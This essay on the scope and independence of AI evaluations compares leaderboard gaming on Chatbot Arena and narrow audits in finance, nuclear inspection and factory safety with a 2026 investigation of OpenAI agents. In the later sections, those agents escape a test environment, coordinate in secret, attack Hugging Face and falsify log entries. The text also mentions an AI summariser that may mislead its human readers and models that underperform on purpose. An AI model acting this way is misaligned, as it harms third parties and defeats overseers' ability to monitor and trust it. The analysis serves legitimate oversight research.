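The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can see some of the trial results that companies leave unpublished. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, and must fix the methods in advance. It then submits the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) draws on the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants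 approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The researchers, who included Rosenthal, looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer when they could not find one.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
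| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, were positive. The FDA's figure was 51%. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals overstated it by about a third. For individual drugs the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

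Missing trials explain only part of this. By the FDA's figures, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37. The remaining rise, from 0.37 to 0.41, seems to have come from how the articles reported those trials. Eleven articles presented a favourable result as the trial's main one, although the main measure fixed in advance had shown no significant effect. Nine of them omitted that measure. A developer could do the same with a single run of Heron's test by waiting to see the scores before choosing which of several measures to put first.

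Each antidepressant still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials, so the drugs were far from Rosenthal's worst case. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

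On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants there. Each developer saw the scores of all its variants, but the public saw only the score of the model the developer released. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main ranking. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate ranking for models that interpret images.

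Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking. The researchers could not see what Meta's variants had scored, so they tested Cohere's own models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from picking the best of many variants, but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

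LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It attributed the gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. In its own simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants added about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and LMArena expected that gain to disappear as new votes arrived.

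The two sides disagree less about luck than they appear to. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable with that much noise, as the operators maintained. But the best of 27 identical copies, each measured with the same noise, would score about 20 points too high on average. Luck could therefore have added roughly 10 to 20 points, depending on the number of votes. That is far less than 100 points, but enough to move a model past several others where scores are close.

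*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. It argues that new votes remove the luck, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is fair, but the argument assumes that the variant Arena's voters prefer is also better for everyone else, which new votes from the same kind of voter cannot test.

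In April 2025 Meta's model Maverick rose to second place in the ranking, which puzzled users who did not find it that good, according to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered an experimental variant that differed from the model it had released. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the ranking's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the variant to appeal to human voters. They added the public version to the ranking and promised to tighten their rules.

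Singh and colleagues also found signs that a developer can improve on Arena-style questions without improving generally. They trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On a set of Arena questions, the version trained on the most Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons against a rival model, while the version trained on none won 23.5%. On a test of general knowledge, the two scored 65.9% and 66.5%, respectively. Arena's operators objected that the comparisons used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge rather than live votes. Still, testing private variants gives a developer more Arena data, because each variant receives prompts from visitors.

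Willison complained that the operators' first reply had skipped the central point, that developers could enter dozens of models and publish only the best. The public could also have used the many hidden scores to judge how reliably each company builds good models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that by May 2025 the site had evaluated over 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests.

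The rules have since changed in stages. In March 2024, the policy of LMSYS (2024), which then ran the ranking, already limited it to models that outsiders could use. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) began to mark a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and the mark stayed until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. That September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena replaced this threshold with a "preliminary" mark for any model it had tested anonymously before release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required developers that wanted a score for a model on early release to confirm in writing that they would release the identical model.

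These changes deal with lucky scores and, in part, with substituted models, but they don't end private selection. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still lets developers test several variants before release and learn the results privately, with no fixed limit. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no change to this between late April and late October. A reader who looks up a model's score still cannot find out how many other variants it beat.

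### Registering, reporting and limiting tests

If a developer registers a test before running it, readers learn that a result should exist and what it was supposed to measure. For Heron, the entry would list the checkpoint, the harness, the number of runs and the main measure, with a date the developer cannot change.

Registration achieves little if nobody acts on the register. All 74 antidepressant trials were on the FDA's list, but only 40 (54%) appeared in journals with results that matched the FDA's judgment. The FDA could insist on complete results because a company needed its approval to sell the drug. Journals had no such power over companies, and most of their readers never compared an article with the FDA's file. By January 2008 twelve journals had agreed to accept only trials registered in advance, and a federal registration requirement had taken effect a month earlier, according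 to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*. Yet Medical News Today quoted Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins, as warning that month that many studies still went unregistered or unreported. An AI evaluator can gain some leverage by contract, for instance by refusing to report scores from tests that the developer did not register.

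A developer could also try ten versions of Heron in private, register a test of the best one, and report that test faithfully. The new run removes the luck that came from picking the highest score, as new votes do on Arena, but readers still don't learn about the nine versions that lost or how closely the developer fitted the winner to the test.

Reporting every run solves more of the problem, because readers can then average the results and see how much they vary. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and allow no withdrawals. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a run. Engineers start many runs that crash or only check the software, and a developer allowed to discard "failed" runs can discard bad results by calling them failures. A workable rule is to count every run that produced a score and give a reason for each exclusion. The evaluator must then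 search for runs that the developer left out.

A cap on private attempts reduces the inflation in the best score but doesn't remove it. With three attempts, the best score is still 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 2.0 for 27 attempts. Singh and colleagues suggested limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time and publishing all scores. On its own, a limit on simultaneous tests would let a developer enter three variants in March and three more in April. A cap also works only where the developer can't run the test without the evaluator. Heron's developer can run a public benchmark on its own computers as often as it likes.

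The main argument for letting the evaluator keep the test questions to itself is that the developer then cannot rehearse on them, and the evaluator knows exactly how many attempts there were. The evaluator should still withhold scores until the developer has committed to a version, because a developer that learns its score after each attempt can adjust the model and try again. The evaluator also has to publish the number of attempts. Arena's operators have always known how many variants each developer tested, but the ranking does not show it.

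Secret questions also force readers to trust whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of this arrangement, classes Chatbot Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators, which hide some or all of their evaluation process. The evaluator may have commercial reasons to please developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. An evaluator that sells private tests to the developers it ranks could lose customers under a rule that exposes the developers' failed attempts.

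## How narrow scope misled auditors in other fields

Many auditors outside AI also depend on the companies or governments they assess, and some of their failures are well documented. In the four cases that follow, accountants, nuclear inspectors and factory auditors mostly reported accurately on what they had examined, but readers wrongly assumed they had examined more.

### Facebook's privacy controls

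In 2011 Facebook settled a privacy case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The resulting order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

The first assessment, which Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC that April, took 13 people fifteen weeks and more than 65 meetings. PwC inspected records and watched procedures, but it was testing "Management's Assertion", a document in which Facebook made nine statements about its own programme, using criteria it had written itself. PwC concluded that the privacy controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, "based upon" the programme that Facebook had described. It did not examine whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

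One of the nine statements was that Facebook gave personal information to outside developers only for disclosed purposes and with users' "implicit or explicit consent". Facebook said it had controls to detect serious misuse by developers, citing user complaints and apps without a working link to a privacy policy as examples. Neither would reveal a developer who quietly passed data to someone else. The public copy of the assessment omits PwC's tests, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they were.

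According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook gave PwC little evidence that it had checked what device makers said about their handling of Facebook data. PwC wrote that this lack of monitoring made faulty privacy settings harder to detect. Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next two assessments.

From 2014 to 2016 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. PwC's assessments covered those years, according to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the assessments through freedom of information requests. In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC found Facebook's privacy controls "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017*, 2018). Facebook already knew about the misuse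 by then, but the public version of the report does not show whether the company had told PwC.

Facebook had told the FTC that the first assessment was an "exhaustive examination" which found that its programme "was operating effectively", but left out PwC's qualifications. FTC staff read the later reports more sceptically, and in 2015 they asked whether PwC had looked at the companies Facebook had bought. Facebook (2015) answered that the order limited the assessment to Facebook, Inc., and PwC confirmed that it had left out affiliates that ran independently, except where they used Facebook's products or controls. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, its client, to forward to the FTC, though it offered to speak to FTC staff directly. The FTC had noticed a gap in the scope but was asking about it through the company being assessed.

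A new 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, changed the assessor's job. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook may not misrepresent anything to the assessor. An FTC fact sheet adds that Facebook must give the assessor all relevant privacy information and reports of incidents. These last two duties probably matter most for a case like Cambridge Analytica, because an assessor who samples a company's records independently can still miss a breach that nobody mentions.

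The consultancy Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order. It reported "gaps and weaknesses" as well as progress, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. This was more critical than PwC's finding, but the assessor and the criteria had both changed, so the new rules may not fully explain the difference. Facebook and the FTC again removed some details before the public saw the report.

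### Binance's bitcoin

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges wanted proof that their deposits existed. One of those exchanges, Binance, hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars for an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement. In such an engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant performs them and reports the factual results. The accountant gives no opinion on what the results mean or whether the checks were the right ones.

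Mazars (2022), in *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report*, listed ten such checks. They covered Binance customers' bitcoin, including tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains, at one moment on the night of 22 November. They excluded Binance's other assets and liabilities, except the collateral behind its loans to customers. Mazars stated that no independence requirements applied to the work, and that further checks might have revealed other matters.

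The evidence about assets was fairly good. Binance supplied a list of its blockchain addresses, and Mazars looked up the balances itself. To test whether Binance controlled an address, Mazars could tell Binance to move a set amount at a set time and then watch the blockchain for the transfer. For some addresses, Mazars relied only on a public website's label naming Binance as the owner, and it noted that such labels do not establish who holds the keys.

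The evidence about debts was weaker, because it came from Binance's own database. Mazars read the scripts that extracted customers' balances and relied on management's explanation of their settings. It watched staff run the scripts, checked the totals and looked for duplicate accounts. Customers could also confirm that the count included their own balance. None of these checks would have revealed a debt that nobody had entered in the database.

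Mazars found that Binance held about 582,486 bitcoins, or 97% of customer balances of 597,602. Binance had lent some 21,860 bitcoins to other customers, who had pledged other assets as security. Subtracting those loans left a net debt of 575,742 bitcoins, which raised the ratio to 101%.

Readers took these figures to show more than Mazars had claimed. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, tweeted "Audited proof of reserves", although Mazars had stated that it was giving no assurance. Bloomberg Law's *Binance Seeks to Reassure Crypto World With Proof of Reserves* (2022) reported that Binance's assets exceeded its total liabilities, but Mazars had compared assets and liabilities only for bitcoin. Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin*, which quoted Zhao's tweet, instead reported a shortfall because it mistook the net debt of 575,742 for Binance's assets.

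Even someone who read the report correctly would have learned little about whether Binance could pay everyone it owed. Suppose an exchange holds 70 bitcoins and owes its customers 95. The day before the accountant's snapshot, it borrows 30 from another company. The accountant finds 100 bitcoins and truthfully reports that the exchange holds 105% of what it owes its customers. The report leaves out the loan because the lender is not a customer, and the exchange can repay it the next day. Nothing in Mazars' report suggests that Binance did this, but none of the ten checks would have ruled it out.

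Critics soon attacked the report. TechCabal quoted John Reed Stark, a former enforcement official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who called it a "red flag" that the report gave no opinion and did not address Binance's internal financial controls. Although Mazars had stated most of these limits itself, people still called the work an audit. No rule changed immediately, but Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) reports that Mazars soon announced it would do no more work of this kind for cryptocurrency companies. Customers still had no full account of what Binance owed.

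### Iraq's declared uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that it is where it should be. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the material Iraq declared for inspection included highly enriched uranium fuel for two research reactors. Inspectors could tell whether that fuel was missing, but they had little chance of finding a factory that Iraq had never declared. The IAEA later wrote that the press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but that "no hard information was available".

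If a government took the accurate finding about declared fuel as reassurance about Iraq as a whole, it was assuming that Iraq had declared everything. After the war, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, which one of them described as "dream conditions" in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, and other governments gave them intelligence. In the summer of 1991, aerial images led inspectors to an army barracks where Iraq was keeping equipment it had removed from an undeclared site. Iraq then admitted on 7 July that it had been enriching uranium.

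According to FAS, Iraq continued to deny working on weapons until mid-October 1991, when it acknowledged during the seventh inspection that it had studied weapon design at Al Tuwaitha, the research centre where the inspected reactors stood. It released considerably more information after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, left the country in August 1995. Even with exceptional access, inspectors needed outside leads and several years to learn what their earlier work had missed.

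In 1991 the IAEA began a review of how to detect undeclared material and activities. Over the next two years its governing board affirmed that the agency already had the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. So the inspectors' narrow focus had come partly from habit, not from limits on their legal authority.

South Africa was an early test of the broader approach. The country had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991 and announced this only in 1993, so inspectors had to assess a weapons programme that no longer existed (SIPRI, 2023). Many countries have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which supplements the ordinary inspection agreement. In countries that apply both faithfully, the IAEA can conclude that it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It had reached this conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020,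 according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. This conclusion is much stronger than one about declared fuel alone, though it still depends on how well the agency has looked.

### The factories in Rana Plaza

Clothing brands often require the factories that supply them to undergo *social audits*, private inspections of working conditions. In June 2012 an Indian affiliate of the German certification company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, one of five garment factories in the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh. The building collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people.

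TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* maintains that the company's auditors missed nothing they had been asked to check, because a social audit did not cover the building's structure. The German government office that handled a complaint about the audit agreed on that point. But in ECCHR's *More for show than safety*, one of the groups behind the complaint asks why the audit report then described the construction quality as good. TÜV Rheinland's defence explains why its auditors found no structural defect, but not why they commented favourably on something they had not examined.

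A buyer reading that comment could reasonably have thought that someone competent had looked at the building. Buyers also had reason not to ask further if, as ECCHR argues, they used such certificates to avoid legal liability. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry* adds that important choices about scope often look like technical details of audit design, and that social audits generally exclude subcontractors' factories.

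After the collapse, brands and unions signed a binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, under which engineers inspected factories. The inspections included the structural checks that had been missing. But the Accord did not cover boilers, and brands kept relying on social audits for those, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory that Accord engineers had inspected repeatedly and TÜV Rheinland had audited.

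### A trial of who appoints and pays the auditor

Facebook chose and paid PwC, and Binance chose Mazars. Auditors chosen by their clients are likely to go easy on them, but these cases don't show how much difference this made. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

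Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

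- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also had engineers take repeat readings at some plants under the old system, and found that auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

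The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest firms. But under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the 0.21 figure, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

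Accurate reports probably changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More scrutiny without a credible threat seems to do less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers' report to their funder, describes a parallel experiment in which raising government inspections from two to four a year produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that too many steps still separated inspections from penalties.

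The trial introduced its changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the payment helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will win more business even when someone checks its work, and if nobody checks, a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose.

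Credit ratings offer some evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator had still not introduced the repeat readings in the field. If the researchers are right about how the parts fit together, we can't assume that the reform cut false reports by the 80% seen in the trial. India's national Environment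 Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

The trial was about honest reporting, not scope. Court rules fixed the format of the audit and the pollutants to measure, and plants knew in advance when the auditor would come, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day. A randomly assigned accountant with a guaranteed fee, given Mazars' ten checks, would still have compared only the exchange's bitcoin holdings with the bitcoin it owed customers.

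### How far these failures carry over to AI

An AI assessment has the same weakness as PwC's assessments whenever the developer writes the standard for its own assessment. If Heron's developer publishes a safety policy and asks an evaluator only whether staff follow it, a favourable answer does not show that the policy is adequate. An evaluator that tests Heron itself can look for dangers that the policy does not mention, but it depends on the developer for information about past incidents, much as PwC depended on Facebook.

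Iraq is the closest parallel to a developer that leaves a model, or a use of one, off the list it gives the evaluator. Most such omissions at AI companies will be less deliberate than Iraq's, but checking the listed items more carefully will not uncover them either. The remedy is harder to copy because inspectors in Iraq had aerial photographs and the backing of the Security Council, whereas a secret run of an AI model leaves most of its traces in the developer's own logs and its staff's memories. An AI evaluator usually has no comparable powers, but it can at least avoid the IAEA's earlier mistake of using less authority than it had.

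Readers can misunderstand an AI evaluation as easily as they misunderstood Mazars' report. A phrase such as "tested by outside experts" may suggest a verdict on the whole model when the experts tested only one kind of risk for a week. Evaluators can help prevent this without any new access. A first step is to avoid praising anything they have not tested, a mistake TÜV Rheinland's auditors apparently made.

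Gujarat's method of appointing auditors would be harder to transfer to AI. The law required its plants to submit audits, and more than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the trial. AI evaluations are mostly voluntary and few organisations can do them, so a developer could decline an evaluator it had not chosen. Repeat checks look more practical. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint, allowing for the normal variation between runs. But Gujarat had agreed ways to measure each pollutant. For many AI risks, two competent evaluators may disagree about what to measure, so a difference between their results would not show that either had been careless or lenient.

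The boiler at Multifabs shows that rules drafted after a failure may cover only what went wrong last time. This is a particular risk in AI, where a model may acquire abilities that nobody thought to list when the contract was signed. A general duty to hand over all relevant information, like Facebook's under the 2019 order, is less likely to go out of date than a list of documents. The company still decides first what is relevant, so the evaluator needs some way to check that decision.

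## How the scope of AI evaluations has been limited

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said on 21 July that it was responsible. Eight days later it agreed to let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues published the results on 26 August and described the terms of their work in detail, including those that hampered the investigation.

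Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. METR took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call this the only external investigation of the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike also helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI's own inquiry.

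The investigators faced limits on their time, the model they could query, the questions they could answer, the records they saw and the material they could publish. Most other AI assessments with a documented limit had only one or two of these.

### Time

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It then invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, for a total of six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts. Semafor put the volume of text at roughly 10,000 typical novels. That is more than 500 novels per person for each of the six days.

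The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI's write-up failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they still expected errors to remain and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

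Short testing periods had already caused concern in 2025. In its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's model o3 that April, METR warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. The Financial Times reported the same month that some of OpenAI's testers were getting days for work that had once taken months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

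Because METR had limited time to test o3, its scores were lower bounds on the model's ability. In the OpenAI investigation, the agents had already acted, so the lack of time instead limited how much of the evidence the investigators could read.

### The model

The investigators could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Congress that the deactivation was permanent.

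The investigators had no working copy of the model that broke into another company, because it had been locked away as an understandable precaution. With a copy, they could have given the model the same exercise with one thing changed, such as a solvable task in place of an impossible one, and seen whether it still attacked. Transcripts record what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down at the time, but they are a poor guide to what the same agents would have done under other instructions. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is a different model and might not behave the same way.

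Extra data can sometimes make up for missing access to a model. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what each one received. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to a classifier's inner workings when the task was to estimate how differently the classifier treated two groups of people. But that access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The systems tested were mostly small and artificial, but the results suggest that an evaluator offered extra data in place of model access should first check whether that data is enough to answer the question.

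A developer can also submit a different version of the model from the one it releases, as Meta did when it entered a customised Maverick on Chatbot Arena. This substitution is harder for readers to notice than a missing model, because the evaluator still produces a score.

### Questions and dates

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
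- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of the hacking exercise contribute to their behaviour?

The first six stayed close to questions METR had published a day earlier as a guide to investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But the agreement left out three topics from METR's guide: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reported that METR considered the last a central question for any such investigation. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the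 quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. It said it chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access that day to the system the agents later used for their messages. Checking this was outside the investigation's scope. The end date has better support, since Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with this. In a short summary, however, Wijk and colleagues themselves gave the period OpenAI had defined as 7–13 July, as did Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

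Important events fell outside these dates. OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference that, since May, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Platformer found OpenAI's discussion of what followed to be minimal.

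The questions limited the investigation as much as the dates did, because all seven concerned the agents or the exercise rather than the company's response. Jackson and Ford list several chances that OpenAI had to stop the agents, including evidence that one of its teams found on 27 June. That date fell within the agreed period, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why nobody acted on the evidence. Readers who want to know whether OpenAI was careless have to rely mainly on OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication and did not check.

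One of the first well-known AI audits was criticised for its narrow scope. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, announced that its assessments had been found to work as advertised on fairness and bias by ORCAA, an auditing consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it did not support such a broad claim. It had not covered the products that worried critics, including those that analysed applicants' faces, a practice HireVue said it was ending.

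ORCAA's narrow question was reasonable. The problem was the announcement, which reached far more people than the audit did. Wijk and colleagues guarded against this by stating the main exclusions on the first page of their report and in their short summary.

### Records

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI staff decided how to collect it. The evidence grew a good deal between the first visit and the third:

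| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered slightly over 90% of activity on the board |

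OpenAI assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. This method, though a natural way to investigate a break-in, can miss agents that planned the work or passed on information. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue without it provided they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without the broader set, saying it would take substantial extra time to assemble.

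The investigators then traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing. They reported this in the draft they gave OpenAI on 7 August. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened, and of what the agents were trying to achieve together, "shifted greatly" during the last visit. A report based only on the first 285 transcripts would have given readers a substantially different account, even though those transcripts were genuine and, as far as the investigators could tell, unredacted. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose them to mislead anyone.

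Some gaps remained in the final data. A few of the agents' conversations took place elsewhere, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The agents had also falsified some entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only falsified entries that were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Earlier evaluators often couldn't see the model's reasoning. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that without it, a test could give the same result whether or not the model was deliberately underperforming. Access has since improved. In August 2025 OpenAI let METR examine GPT-5's reasoning, where METR noticed that the model was somewhat aware of being tested. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could see their reasoning.

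### Publication

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version that the investigators gave OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

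The cap on quotations probably had little effect on the conclusions, since the investigators had already seen the passages they paraphrased. It mainly affected readers, who cannot check whether a paraphrase makes an agent's reasoning sound better or worse than it was.

METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outside investigators after the next incident. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations had also affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. Readers can reasonably trust the report's facts more than its tone, particularly where it praises or criticises OpenAI.

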